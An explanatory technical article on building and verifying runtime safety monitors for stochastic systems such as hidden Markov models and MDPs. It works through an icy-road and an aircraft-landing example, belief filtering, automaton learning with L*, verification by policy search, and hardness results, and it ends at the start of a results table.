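# Building safety monitors with proven guarantees for stochastic systems, compared with testing them afterwards

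## What a safety monitor does and what it means for one to be correct

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a running system's observations and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. *Furore*, a Dutch project on monitoring under uncertainty, compares such programs to the dashboard lights that warn a driver about the car's state. A safety monitor is a runtime monitor whose alarm means the system is probably in danger. It matters most in machines that act on their own, such as self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft.

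Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies these programs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts it with model checking, in which a computer checks, before the system runs, every behaviour that a model of the system allows. A monitor follows only the current execution, using only the sensor readings.

An alarm improves safety only if something responds to it. Usually the system switches to a fallback, which is a safe action or a simpler controller. In *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, the computer scientist Sebastian Junges gives the example of stopping a car. For an aircraft about to land, the fallback is a go-around, in which the plane breaks off the approach and climbs away.

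### An aircraft, a runway and a vehicle

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses a running example in which an autonomous plane descends towards a runway that a maintenance vehicle may be about to cross. At each step, a perception module on the plane reports the vehicle's position, with errors that become rarer as the plane gets closer. Suppose the module reports the vehicle twice at its starting position and then once in the middle. If the last report is right and the plane is almost down, a collision may be seconds away. If it is wrong, a go-around would waste time and fuel. The last report alone is not enough to determine which is the case, but the whole sequence of reports provides more information.

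For the same scenario, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define safety as keeping a minimum distance between the plane and ground traffic at all times. The monitor estimates how likely the landing is to violate that minimum and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

A real monitor failed at a closely related task on 22 March 2026, when a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport struck a fire truck crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The airport's surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with transponder signals to alert the control tower to likely conflicts on the ground, but it gave no alert. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), seven emergency vehicles without transponders had gathered close together on a taxiway.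 Their radar targets kept merging and separating, so the system could not establish reliable tracks and displayed only two targets for the seven vehicles.

A second warning, the red lights at the runway entrance, did work. ASDE-X switches these lights on automatically when a plane approaches, and they were on as the truck drove towards the runway. A controller had cleared the truck to cross, and it kept going.

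### Hidden states, random moves and unreliable sensors

These cases show why a monitor has to use probabilities. The vehicle's true position is hidden from it. The vehicle's next move is uncertain, since the driver may wait or go. The sensor also sometimes makes errors or, as at LaGuardia, reports several objects as one.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a standard model of such a system. At each step the system is in one of a finite number of states and emits an observation. It moves between states with known probabilities that depend only on the current state. The monitor receives only the observations, and the sequence so far is called the trace. A related model, the Markov decision process (MDP), leaves open any choice that nobody can put a probability on, such as whether a driver will obey an instruction to wait.

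Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use an HMM small enough to work through by hand. A car drives along a road with icy patches and may slide off it:

| Current state | Next: dry road | Next: icy road | Next: off the road | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | dry |
| Icy road | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | icy |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 | icy |

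The car starts on a dry road, and once it has left the road it never returns. The sensor reads "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on an icy road and off the road. A "dry" reading therefore proves that the car is still on the road, but an "icy" reading on its own doesn't show whether the car has left it.

In the classical monitoring that Bollig describes, which uses logic without probabilities, a monitor outputs true or false once the observations settle whether a property holds, and a question mark until then. For the property "the car never leaves the road", it would output a question mark forever, because any run of icy readings is compatible with a car that is still on the ice, and a car on a dry stretch may still slide off later. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) contains a general theorem that no runtime check can distinguish a safe state from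 an unsafe one if both produce the same observations. Designers must then rule out the unsafe state by an argument made in advance, or permit only actions that are acceptable in both states. If the observations differ slightly, this requirement relaxes only in proportion to the difference.

In the icy road example, a car on ice returns to a dry stretch half the time, while a car in the ditch gives icy readings for ever, so each further icy reading makes the ditch more likely. The readings never prove that the car has left the road, but a monitor can act on the probability that it has.

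### Risk, thresholds and the definition of correctness

The definition of a correct monitor starts with the state risk, a number that the designer assigns to each state. It might be the probability of a crash within the next few steps. In the icy road example, it is 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. The monitor cannot determine the state risk directly because the state is hidden. However, one can use the model to compute the trace risk, which is the expected state risk of the current state, given the trace. On the icy road, this is the probability that the car is off the road, given the readings so far.

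The designer then sets two thresholds. A trace whose risk is above the upper threshold is unsafe and calls for an alarm. A trace whose risk is below the lower threshold is safe and calls for silence. If the thresholds differ, either verdict is acceptable on the traces in between, which leaves room for a simpler monitor. The last ingredient is a horizon, here a limit on the length of the traces. (A state risk such as "a crash within ten steps" has a horizon of its own, which limits how far ahead the prediction reaches.)

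A missed alarm is an unsafe trace on which the monitor stays silent. A false alarm is a safe trace on which it raises an alarm. A correct monitor has neither, on any trace up to the horizon. In symbols, let R(τ) be the risk of a trace τ, let λₛ ≤ λᵤ be the lower and upper thresholds, and let h be the horizon. A monitor is correct for a given HMM if, for every trace τ of at most h observations that the HMM can produce,

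- it raises an alarm whenever R(τ) > λᵤ, and
- it stays silent whenever R(τ) < λₛ.

With both thresholds at 0.25 and a horizon of three, the icy road can produce only four traces:

| Trace | Trace risk | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | silence |
| dry, icy | 0.10 | silence |
| dry, icy, dry | 0 | silence |
| dry, icy, icy | 13/22, about 0.59 | alarm |

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the last two readings are both icy is therefore correct. One that raises an alarm at every icy reading gives a false alarm on "dry, icy", and one that waits for three icy readings in a row misses the alarm on "dry, icy, icy". The correct monitor only has to track whether it has just read zero, one or at least two icy readings in a row, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Here, accepting means raising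 the alarm. Because the monitor has so few states and calculates no probabilities while the car is driving, it suits a small onboard computer with little time or memory to spare.

A monitor is correct if the readings justify its output, even if that output later turns out to be wrong about a particular car. After "dry, icy", the correct monitor is silent, although one car in ten is already in the ditch. After "dry, icy, icy", it raises an alarm, although about 41 per cent of the cars are still on the road. Someone who finds it intolerable for the monitor to stay silent when one car in ten has crashed would need to lower the thresholds or buy a better sensor.

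Lowering the threshold causes more needless stops and go-arounds. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making self-driving cars verifiably safe, calls for a monitor that is verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when it must) and sensitive (it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions). It argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be all three at once, and that vision makes the conflict worse because it generally requires neural networks. A proof of correctness in the sense above covers both missed and false alarms, but only for the conditions and sensor errors included in the model.

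### Two routes to confidence in a monitor

Engineers can come to trust a monitor in broadly two ways. The first is to derive it from a model of the system using a procedure that guarantees a correct result. Computer scientists call this procedure synthesis and the resulting monitor correct by construction. The second is post-hoc testing, in which engineers build the monitor by any method, such as training a classifier on past data, and then test it on sampled or recorded executions.

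Van der Maas and Junges, who developed a synthesis method for HMMs, argue in part that a monitor is itself safety-critical and so needs extensive validation. This seems right, and engineering practice already reflects it. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) deals with Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. In safety-critical uses, Copilot monitors become part of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is ready for its mission. Engineers must then show that the monitor enforces the property they intended and that the compiled code does what the monitor program prescribes. Synthesis from an HMM helps with the first task, but the compiled code needs separate evidence.

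*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for systems with learned components, also cautions that synthesizing a monitor is not enough for runtime assurance. Engineers must check the candidate monitor against the property it was synthesized from, and the monitor must then watch the deployed system, with a shield or a safe controller ready to intervene.

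Proponents also argue that there are too many traces to check one by one. The icy road can produce only two different traces of three readings, but 55 of ten readings, 75,025 of twenty-five and about 3.5 × 10²⁰ of a hundred. A proof covers every trace. A test on samples misses nearly all the long ones, so a monitor can pass it and still fail on a rare trace.

Van der Maas and Junges report proving a monitor correct on up to 10²² traces. That figure is too high, because the benchmark behind it has 72 possible observations and a horizon of ten, which allow fewer than 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Their counts for the icy road benchmark fit powers of e (about 2.718) rather than powers of ten. If the other benchmarks contain the same error, the true maximum is a few billion, which a computer could enumerate. The argument that there are too many traces to check individually is therefore stronger at longer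 horizons than at the ones in these experiments, although longer horizons also make the proof much slower.

A synthesized monitor is proven correct only for the model, which may not match the real road. Suppose the real chance of sliding off from a dry stretch is 0.3, rather than the 0.1 in the model. Then the trace "dry, icy" has a risk of 0.3, which is above the threshold, and the monitor misses an alarm on the second reading even though the proof is still valid. Van der Maas and Junges explicitly assume that the HMM adequately describes the system and its sensors, and that the designer has full access to it. Skurka and colleagues consider getting a sufficiently accurate model a key challenge for the whole approach. The LaGuardia collision suggests how a model might fall short. A designer who had modelled every vehicle as a separate radar target could have proved a monitor correct for that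 model and still have had no alert that night.

Testing only partly avoids this concern. Recordings of the real system do not depend on a model, but they contain only the situations that occurred, and someone still has to decide which of those should have triggered an alarm. If the test traces come from the same HMM as the monitor, a mistake in the HMM will also distort the test.

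## Modelling the system and computing risk from observations

To decide whether an alarm on a trace is right, an engineer must compute the trace's risk from a model of the system. For a hidden Markov model (HMM), this takes a few lines of arithmetic per observation. The computation is much harder when the model contains choices with no known probability.

### Updating a belief after each observation

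If r(s) is the state risk of state s, and Pr(s | τ) is the probability that the system is now in s given the trace τ, the trace risk in an HMM is

R(τ) = Σₛ Pr(s | τ) · r(s).

The designer supplies r, so the monitor only has to work out the probabilities Pr(s | τ), which together make up its belief. The standard method is forward filtering. After each new observation, the monitor updates its belief in three steps:

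1. Predict: move the belief forward one step, using the model's transition probabilities.
2. Discard: set the probability of every state that does not fit the observation to zero.
3. Renormalise: divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

In the icy road example, the car starts on a dry stretch, and three icy readings then change the belief as follows. Each cell gives the probabilities that the car is on dry road, on icy road and off the road.

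| Reading | Prediction | Belief after the reading | Trace risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | (start) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| icy | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1/10 |
| icy | 0.45, 0.225, 0.325 | 0, 9/22, 13/22 | 13/22, about 0.59 |
| icy | 0.205, 0.102, 0.693 | 0, 9/70, 61/70 | 61/70, about 0.87 |

A dry reading at the end would instead have discarded both the ice and the ditch.

Real sensors are rarely this clear-cut, since several states can produce the same reading with different probabilities. The monitor then multiplies each state's predicted probability by the chance that this state would produce the reading. Discarding is the special case where that chance is 0 or 1. In symbols, if b is the old belief, P(s, t) the probability of moving from s to t, and O(t, z) the probability that state t produces observation z, the new belief is

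b′(t) = O(t, z) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, t) / N,

where N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Junges and colleagues work through such a step for the plane and the maintenance vehicle. The vehicle is equally likely to have stayed at its starting position or moved to the middle. The perception module reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is not. After a report of "middle", the vehicle is there with probability 9/13.

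Filtering takes little computation for an HMM because the monitor stores one number per state, and the work per observation depends on the size of the model, not on how long the monitor has been running. Both facts require a finite number of states, which rules out models with continuous positions and speeds. However, exact fractions get longer with every reading. Rounding the probabilities upwards avoids this and ensures that the monitor never underestimates the risk of a trace, though the overestimate grows over time.

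Researchers in runtime verification took up these ideas between about 2008 and 2011, with Sistla and Srinivas (2008), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Stochastic Systems*, among the first. Wilcox and Williams (2010), in *Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems*, treated safety monitoring as a filtering problem for hardware that degrades with age, such as a semi-autonomous car. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, paired the HMM with a finite automaton that tracks the safety property, which helps when the property depends on the past as well as the current state. In their case study, a simulated Mars rover mission, every command to an instrument had to succeed eventually without failing first.

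Stoller and colleagues also dealt with missing observations, which arise when a monitor skips some events to save computing time. At a gap, the monitor still predicts but discards nothing, because it has no observation to check against. Suppose the icy road sensor reports dry, icy, nothing, icy. The risk is 0.48, compared with 0.87 if the missing reading was icy and 0.10 if it was dry. Their method also covers gaps of unknown length if the designer can give a probability distribution for the length.

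### What the state risk should measure

So far, the state risk on the icy road has been 1 in the ditch and 0 elsewhere, so the monitor estimates whether an accident has already happened. A useful monitor usually has to look ahead. The designer can choose as state risk the probability of a crash within the next H steps, which a model checker computes for every state before the system runs. For the icy road, the calculation starts from the old state risk, r₀, and works backwards one step at a time:

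r_H(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · r_{H−1}(t).

Junges and colleagues do this with Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker. The designer writes the dangerous event as a logical formula, and Storm returns a number for each state, which the monitor looks up as it runs. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, combine the filter and the look-ahead in one matrix formula for the probability of failure within k steps, given the observations so far. They use it to choose which sensor to query when bandwidth is limited, favouring queries that leave the least uncertainty about whether a failure is coming.

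The look-ahead changes the verdicts:

| Steps ahead | State risk on dry road | State risk on ice | Risk of "dry" | Risk of "dry, icy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.3625 | 0.325 | 0.426 |

If 1,000 cars use the correct monitor with a threshold of 0.25 and no look-ahead, 100 of them have left the road without an alarm by the second reading. By the third, 450 are on a dry stretch, 225 are on ice and 325 are in the ditch. The monitor now raises an alarm for the cars on ice and in the ditch. This is too late for those in the ditch, but by definition the monitor has missed no alarm.

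Looking one step ahead helps because the monitor then raises an alarm after the first icy reading, when 900 cars are still on the ice. A fallback that stopped them at once would save the 225 that would otherwise slide off next, but it would also stop 675 that would have got through that step. It would not help the 100 cars that slid off straight from the dry stretch. Warning those cars in time requires a threshold below 0.10, but then the alarm goes off at the first reading and no car sets off. Looking two steps ahead with the threshold still at 0.25 has the same effect.

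A correct monitor therefore still permits accidents. The number depends on the look-ahead, the threshold and the speed of the fallback, all of which someone has to choose. One way to set the threshold is to assign a loss to each kind of mistake. Let c be the loss from raising an alarm when the system is safe, and L the loss from failing to raise one when it is in danger. At risk p, raising the alarm has the lower expected loss if p · L > (1 − p) · c, that is, if p > c/(c + L). A threshold of 0.25 therefore treats a missing alarm for an endangered car as only three times as bad as a needless stop, which seems far too lenient for most roads.

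This calculation covers a single moment, but a monitor can also wait for another reading. *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of a research project, describes a monitor that compares the expected future cost of raising the alarm now with the expected future cost of continuing. Computing the best policy exactly is intractable, so the researchers approximated it by sampling possible futures and tested the approximation in simulation and on a mobile robot.

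### Choices without known probabilities

For ice and sensor noise, an engineer can estimate the probabilities that an HMM needs from measurements. For a driver's decisions this is much harder, and an MDP can leave them open. (A model can also give each probability as a range, which suits estimates from limited data.)

Junges and colleagues combine a model of the world and a model of the sensor into a single MDP. Each way of settling all the MDP's open choices gives a purely probabilistic model with its own risk for the trace, and they define the trace risk as the highest of these. A monitor using this definition never underestimates the danger, whatever the driver does. However, it can be very pessimistic, because a behaviour that would produce the observed readings once in a million runs counts as much as one that would produce them half the time. Designers who have some idea how drivers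 behave may get fewer needless alarms by putting that knowledge in the model.

If a model has open choices but no probabilities, monitoring is again easy. The monitor keeps a list of the states that fit the trace and takes the highest risk among them. Monitoring becomes hard when a model has both choices and probabilities. Suppose that on each icy stretch the driver may go slowly, with the probabilities used so far, or fast, with probability 0.25 of moving to dry road, 0.25 of staying on ice and 0.5 of going off the road. After "dry, icy, icy" there are two possible beliefs. The car is off the road with probability 13/22 (about 0.59) if the driver went slowly and 22/31 (about 0.71) if the driver went fast. After a third icy reading there are four possible beliefs, with risks of 0.871, 0.886, 0.915 and 0.922. Each further icy reading doubles the number of beliefs.

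The monitor doesn't need most of these beliefs. Trace risk is a weighted average, so a belief that is a mixture of other beliefs can't have a higher risk than all of them. The highest risk therefore always occurs at a corner of the beliefs' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. On the icy road, only two states fit an icy reading, so all the beliefs lie on a line and the hull has two corners, 0.871 and 0.922 after the third icy reading. The monitor can discard all the beliefs between them, however long it runs.

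The number of corners of the shape can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues construct a family of MDPs in which the system is in one of n pairs of states, each pair with probability 1/n. An open choice in each pair determines whether the system is in the "high" or the "low" state, and the observations never reveal which. Every combination of highs and lows is a separate corner, so a model with 2n + 1 states has 2ⁿ corners, which is over a billion for 61 states.

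The monitor also cannot safely drop corners whose current risk is low. The same researchers prove that in some models, every corner becomes the riskiest one under some continuation of the trace. Rounding small probabilities to zero is also unsafe. In one of their examples, a monitor that drops a state whose probability is 1/4 assigns probability zero to the actual trace at the next reading. In general, there is no limit on how far off rounding can make the risk estimate.

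### Unrolling the model and restarting

Junges and colleagues avoid tracking beliefs altogether by turning the trace risk into the probability of reaching a particular state, a quantity that model checkers already compute well. They build a new MDP as follows:

1. Unroll the model along the trace, with a separate copy of every state for each time step.
2. Add a state called "goal" and a state called "sink". From each state s at the last step, move to the goal with probability r(s) and to the sink otherwise. (Risks greater than 1 have to be scaled down first.)
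3. Wherever a state does not match the observation at that time step, send the system back to the start.

The trace risk equals the highest probability of ever reaching the goal. This resembles a simple way of estimating a conditional probability by simulation, which is to run the system many times, discard every run that doesn't match the observations and estimate the probability from the rest.

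For the trace "dry, icy, icy" and the original icy road, a run from the start has three possible outcomes. With probability 13/40 the car ends in the ditch and the run reaches the goal. With probability 9/40 it is still on the ice and the run ends in the sink. With probability 18/40 it is on a dry stretch, which does not match the last reading, so the run starts again. If x is the probability of eventually reaching the goal, then x = 13/40 + (18/40) · x, which gives

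x = (13/40) / (22/40) = 13/22,

as the filter did. If the driver may also go fast, the model checker finds the worst choice, and the answer rises to 22/31. It does so without listing every combination of choices, because finding the highest probability of reaching a state in an MDP is a linear programming problem. The time required is polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the trace. The price is memory, since the unrolled model grows with each observation.

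Restarting also creates loops back to the start of the model. These are among the hardest structures for value iteration, which many model checkers use to improve an estimate by repeated passes over the model. If a trace is improbable, nearly every run restarts. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) removes the loops. A monitor only has to determine whether the risk exceeds a threshold λ, so the method gives each run a score. A run that matches the trace scores 1 − λ if it ends in danger and −λ if it ends safely, and a run that does not match scores 0. The risk exceeds λ exactly when the highest expected score is positive. For "dry, icy, icy" with the slow driver and λ = 0.25, the expected score is (13/40) · 0.75 − (9/40) · 0.25 = 3/16, so the monitor should raise the alarm.

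An unrolled model has no loops, so this check takes time proportional to the model's size. To find the risk, the method tries λ = 0.5 and then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer. Nine rounds give the risk to within 0.001. Češka and colleagues report that, on benchmarks that include runtime monitoring, this method is up to several orders of magnitude faster than the restart method. *noDice* (2026), on inference in probabilistic programs, lists restarting and this halving search, which Storm now includes, as the two general algorithms for the problem.

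### How fast the methods run

In their 2021 experiments, Junges and colleagues tested the methods on models of the landing plane and two kinds of robot. One robot must not run out of battery between charging stations, and the other must not collide with a second robot. For each model, they sampled 50 traces of up to 500 observations and allowed one second of computing per observation on one laptop core. The table shows how many of the 50 traces each method completed within this limit. The restart method appears twice, once with an exact solver and once with a faster iterative one.

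| Model | States | Filtering, all beliefs | Filtering, corners only | Restart, exact | Restart, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane, simple sensor | 20,910 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing plane, sensor with two modes | 41,820 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Robot with battery, sensor with two modes | 90,145 | 0 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Two robots, second robot's intention hidden | 377,101 | 2 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
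| Two robots, limited view | 2,161 | 0 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Keeping only the corners turns failure into success in three of the five models. Model size matters surprisingly little. Filtering handled the largest model because the monitor saw everything except the second robot's intended direction, and at most four states ever fitted the readings. It failed on the smallest, where the second robot was often out of sight and could have been in many places. With the exact solver, the restart method took at most 0.08 seconds on average to process the 500th observation, excluding traces on which it had already failed. The iterative solver was usually much faster, though it failed more often on both two-robot models.

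These times suggest that a monitor could compute the worst-case risk while the system runs, at least if the system can wait a fraction of a second and carry a processor like a laptop's. They do not show how useful the alarms would be, because the traces came from the same models that the monitors used, and a simulator made the open choices at random.

### When a monitor can detect a fault at all

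Computing the risk exactly helps little if the observations carry too little information. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) determine when a monitor can detect a hidden fault. They consider HMMs that eventually settle permanently into either good or faulty behaviour. Such a system is monitorable if, for every error rate ε above zero, some monitor raises an alarm on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the faulty runs and on at most a fraction ε of the good ones. This definition, unlike that of a correct monitor, is based on whether each run was actually faulty.

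Kiefer and Sistla prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a system is monitorable, correcting an earlier claim, in a paper co-written by Sistla, that no algorithm could. For monitorable systems, they construct monitors whose error rate falls exponentially with the number of observations. One such monitor raises an alarm on every faulty run with probability 1, and the probability that it ever raises one on a good run is at most ε.

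Detecting a fault can still take a long time. Suppose that a good system outputs "a" with probability ½ + δ and "b" otherwise, and that a fault reverses the two probabilities. The number of observations needed grows in proportion to (1/δ²) · log(1/ε). Cutting the error rate ε from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles the wait, but halving δ quadruples it. If a plane is a few seconds from touchdown, a monitor that would eventually detect a fault may be too slow to help.

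Other systems are not monitorable at all. For example, suppose a machine has a fault from the start with probability 0.1. Its first reading is "high" with probability 0.6 if it is faulty and 0.4 if it is not, and every later reading has the same probabilities in both cases. After a "high" first reading, the probability of a fault is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) = 1/7, or about 0.14, and later readings never change it. With a threshold of 0.25, no trace requires an alarm, so a program that never raises one is a correct monitor for this machine even though it misses every fault.

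## Synthesising a monitor and proving it correct

A program is already a correct monitor if it computes the trace risk exactly after every reading and compares it with the threshold. A finite automaton replaces that calculation with one table lookup per reading. People can also inspect an automaton, at least if it has few states.

If the length of the traces is limited, a correct automaton always exists, because the set of unsafe traces is finite and an automaton can store them all as the branches of a tree. Such a tree would usually be enormous, so the hard part is finding a much smaller automaton and proving it correct. Junges, Seshia and Torfah (2024), in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, learned monitors for MDPs but checked them only on sampled traces. Van der Maas and Junges replaced the sampling with a proof, which gave the first correct-by-construction method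 for finite-automaton monitors of HMMs.

### Learning the automaton

The method builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The answer to a membership query is the verdict that a monitor should give on a given trace. An equivalence query submits a candidate monitor, and the answer is either confirmation that the candidate is correct or a counterexample, which is a trace on which it gives the wrong verdict.

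In this setting, answering a membership query means computing the risk of one trace, either by filtering or with the restart construction. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer, and a verifier handles them by searching all traces up to the horizon for a missed or false alarm.

Suppose that both thresholds on the icy road are 0.25 and the horizon is ten readings. L* first checks the empty trace, "dry" and "icy". All three call for silence, so the first candidate has a single state and never raises an alarm. The verifier refutes it with "dry, icy, icy", whose risk is 13/22. L* now has to decide which beginnings of this counterexample need separate states. Two traces need separate states if some continuation calls for an alarm after one and silence after the other. Further membership queries give these verdicts:

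| Trace so far | Verdict now | After one more icy reading | After two more icy readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no readings) | silence | silence | silence |
| dry | silence | silence | alarm |
| dry, icy | silence | alarm | alarm |
| dry, icy, icy | alarm | alarm | alarm |

No two rows match, so the second candidate has four states, one for each row. Comparing rows also determines the transitions. Another icy reading after "dry, icy, icy" produces the last row again, so the alarm stays on. A dry reading after an icy one produces the row for "dry", so the count of icy readings starts again. The verifier finds no mistake in this candidate, so the loop ends after 19 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The resulting monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row.

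With a threshold of 0.7, "dry, icy, icy" would no longer require an alarm. The verifier would refute the silent candidate with "dry, icy, icy, icy", whose risk is 61/70, and the final monitor would raise an alarm only after three icy readings. The loop always ends because each counterexample leads to at least one new state and the automaton that matches all the membership answers is finite.

### Traces outside the proof

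A hand-written monitor for the icy road needs only three states. In the model, the first reading is always dry and there are never two dry readings in a row. The learned monitor has a fourth state because L* also needs a verdict on traces that break these rules. Van der Maas and Junges assign these traces the verdict "silence", which they describe as an arbitrary design decision.

The answer a monitor gives for impossible traces matters if the model is wrong. Suppose a real road produces "dry, dry, icy, icy", which the model rules out. The hand-written monitor raises an alarm, while the learned one stays silent until the next dry reading, however many icy ones come first. Both monitors are correct for the model. Answering "alarm" for impossible traces would also satisfy the definition, and it seems safer, since such a trace shows that the model has failed.

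Traces longer than the horizon also get the answer "silence". If the horizon on the icy road were three readings instead of ten, the same run of L* would produce a monitor that raises an alarm on "dry, icy, icy" and drops it at the next icy reading, although the risk has risen to 0.87. The horizon therefore has to cover the monitor's whole running time, unless the first alarm triggers a fallback that ends the run. Most experiments with this method use a horizon of ten readings, or only ten seconds at one reading per second.

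### How the verifier searches for a mistake

The verifier has to find a misclassified trace or prove that none exists. Van der Maas and Junges turn this into a search for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state of an MDP. For missed alarms on traces of exactly h readings, the construction has four steps:

1. Combine the model and the monitor. Each state of the combined model pairs a state of the system with a state of the monitor, such as "car on ice, one icy reading so far".
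2. Unroll the combined model to the horizon, as in the restart construction, with a "danger" state as the goal and a "safe" state as the sink. If the monitor raises an alarm at the last step, the trace cannot be a missed alarm, and the run goes back to the start.
3. Turn the next observation into an action. In each state, the policy picks the next reading. The run continues if the system moves to a state with that reading and goes back to the start if it does not.
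4. Require the policy to pick the same action in all states at the same time step.

A policy that obeys the last rule fixes one reading for each step, so it corresponds to exactly one trace. If the monitor raises no alarm on that trace, the probability of reaching "danger" equals the trace risk, for the same reason as in the restart construction. If it does raise one, the probability is zero. A missed alarm therefore exists exactly when some policy reaches "danger" with a probability above the upper threshold.

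The rule in step 4 is needed because without it a policy could choose readings based on the hidden state. For example, if the monitor never raises an alarm and traces have four readings, a policy that ignores the rule can pick "dry" whenever the car is on ice. If the car reaches a dry stretch, the policy picks "dry" again, which is impossible, so the run goes back to the start. If the car is in the ditch, the policy picks "icy" every time. The only runs that finish are those in which the car slid off at the first move, so the probability of danger is 1. The true maximum risk for a trace of four readings is 61/70, or about 0.87.

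The search itself uses PAYNT, a tool for synthesising probabilistic programs. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, describe its strategy for a closely related problem, finding small controllers for systems whose state is hidden. PAYNT starts with the family of all permitted policies and drops the same-choice rule. This leaves an ordinary MDP, which a model checker can solve quickly. Its best value is an upper bound for every policy in the family:

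- If the bound is below the threshold, PAYNT discards the whole family.
- If the bound is above the threshold and the best policy happens to obey the rule, PAYNT has found a solution.
- Otherwise, PAYNT picks a point at which the policy breaks the rule, splits the family according to the choice made there, and repeats the process on each part.

When several choices conflict, the tool estimates which one matters most and splits on that one. It can also test individual policies and use the reasons for their failure to discard others.

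For the silent monitor and traces of four readings, the first bound is 1, but the best policy breaks the rule by picking "dry" for the third reading if the car is on ice and "icy" if it is in the ditch. PAYNT can then split the traces into those with a dry third reading and those with an icy one. In the icy family, the best policy picks the trace "dry, icy, icy, icy" and reaches danger with probability 61/70. It obeys the rule, so the verifier returns this trace as a missed alarm.

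For the correct monitor, which raises an alarm after two icy readings, the first bound is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.25. A single calculation therefore proves that no trace of four readings is a missed alarm, so the verifier can avoid examining traces one by one. How often it has to split a family depends on how much a policy could gain by using the hidden state.

To adapt the construction to false alarms, the verifier keeps only the traces on which the monitor raises an alarm and looks for one that ends in "safe" with probability above 1 minus the lower threshold. Minimising the probability of "danger" would not work, because a policy that keeps returning to the start forever reaches "danger" with probability zero but corresponds to no real trace. To cover traces shorter than the horizon, the policy first chooses a length and the run starts partway through the unrolled model, which avoids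 building a separate model for each length.

The proof is an exhaustive search by software, so it is only as reliable as PAYNT, the model checker Storm and the code that connects them. Van der Maas and Junges use exact fractions throughout, which rules out rounding errors, but their prototype, ToVer, does not produce a separate proof that an independent program could check.

### Why verification is hard in general

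Computing the risk of a given trace in an HMM is easy. Finding the trace with the highest risk is not, and van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP are yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof. Here the proof is a single misclassified trace, since a computer can quickly run the monitor on it and calculate its risk. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. (The result measures time against the horizon itself, not against the number of digits needed to write the horizon down.)

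The hardness proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values for variables that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or y", all of which have to be true at once. Van der Maas and Junges turn such a formula into an HMM that works as follows:

1. The system secretly picks one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m.
2. It goes through the variables in order and outputs "true" or "false" for each with equal probability.
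3. It ends in a dangerous state if these truth values satisfy the secret clause, and in a safe state otherwise.

The trace consists of the truth values and contains no information about the secret clause, because the outputs are equally likely whichever clause the system picked. The trace risk is therefore the fraction of clauses that the truth values satisfy, and a trace with risk 1 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

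The trace "true, true" satisfies both clauses of the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)", so its risk is 1. If we add the clause "not y", every trace satisfies exactly two of the three clauses and has a risk of 2/3. With a threshold of 0.9, a monitor that never raises an alarm is incorrect for the first formula and correct for the second. An efficient way to verify even this trivial monitor would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently.

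Even approximating the highest trace risk is hard. In the same construction, this risk equals the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment of truth values can satisfy. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that this fraction is hard to approximate, even if every clause has exactly three variables. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish a highest risk of 1 from one slightly above 7/8. An upper bound that ignores the same-choice rule is still valid, but for some models it must be too high to distinguish these cases.

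These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every model, but a verifier may still be fast on the models engineers care about.

### How far the verifier scales

Van der Maas and Junges tested ToVer on a single processor thread with 15 GiB of memory. The models include versions of the landing plane and robot examples, the icy road, and the board game Snakes and Ladders. The table gives the times for verifying monitors that turned out to be correct:

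| Model | Model states | Possible readings | Monitor states | Horizon (readings) | Check | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
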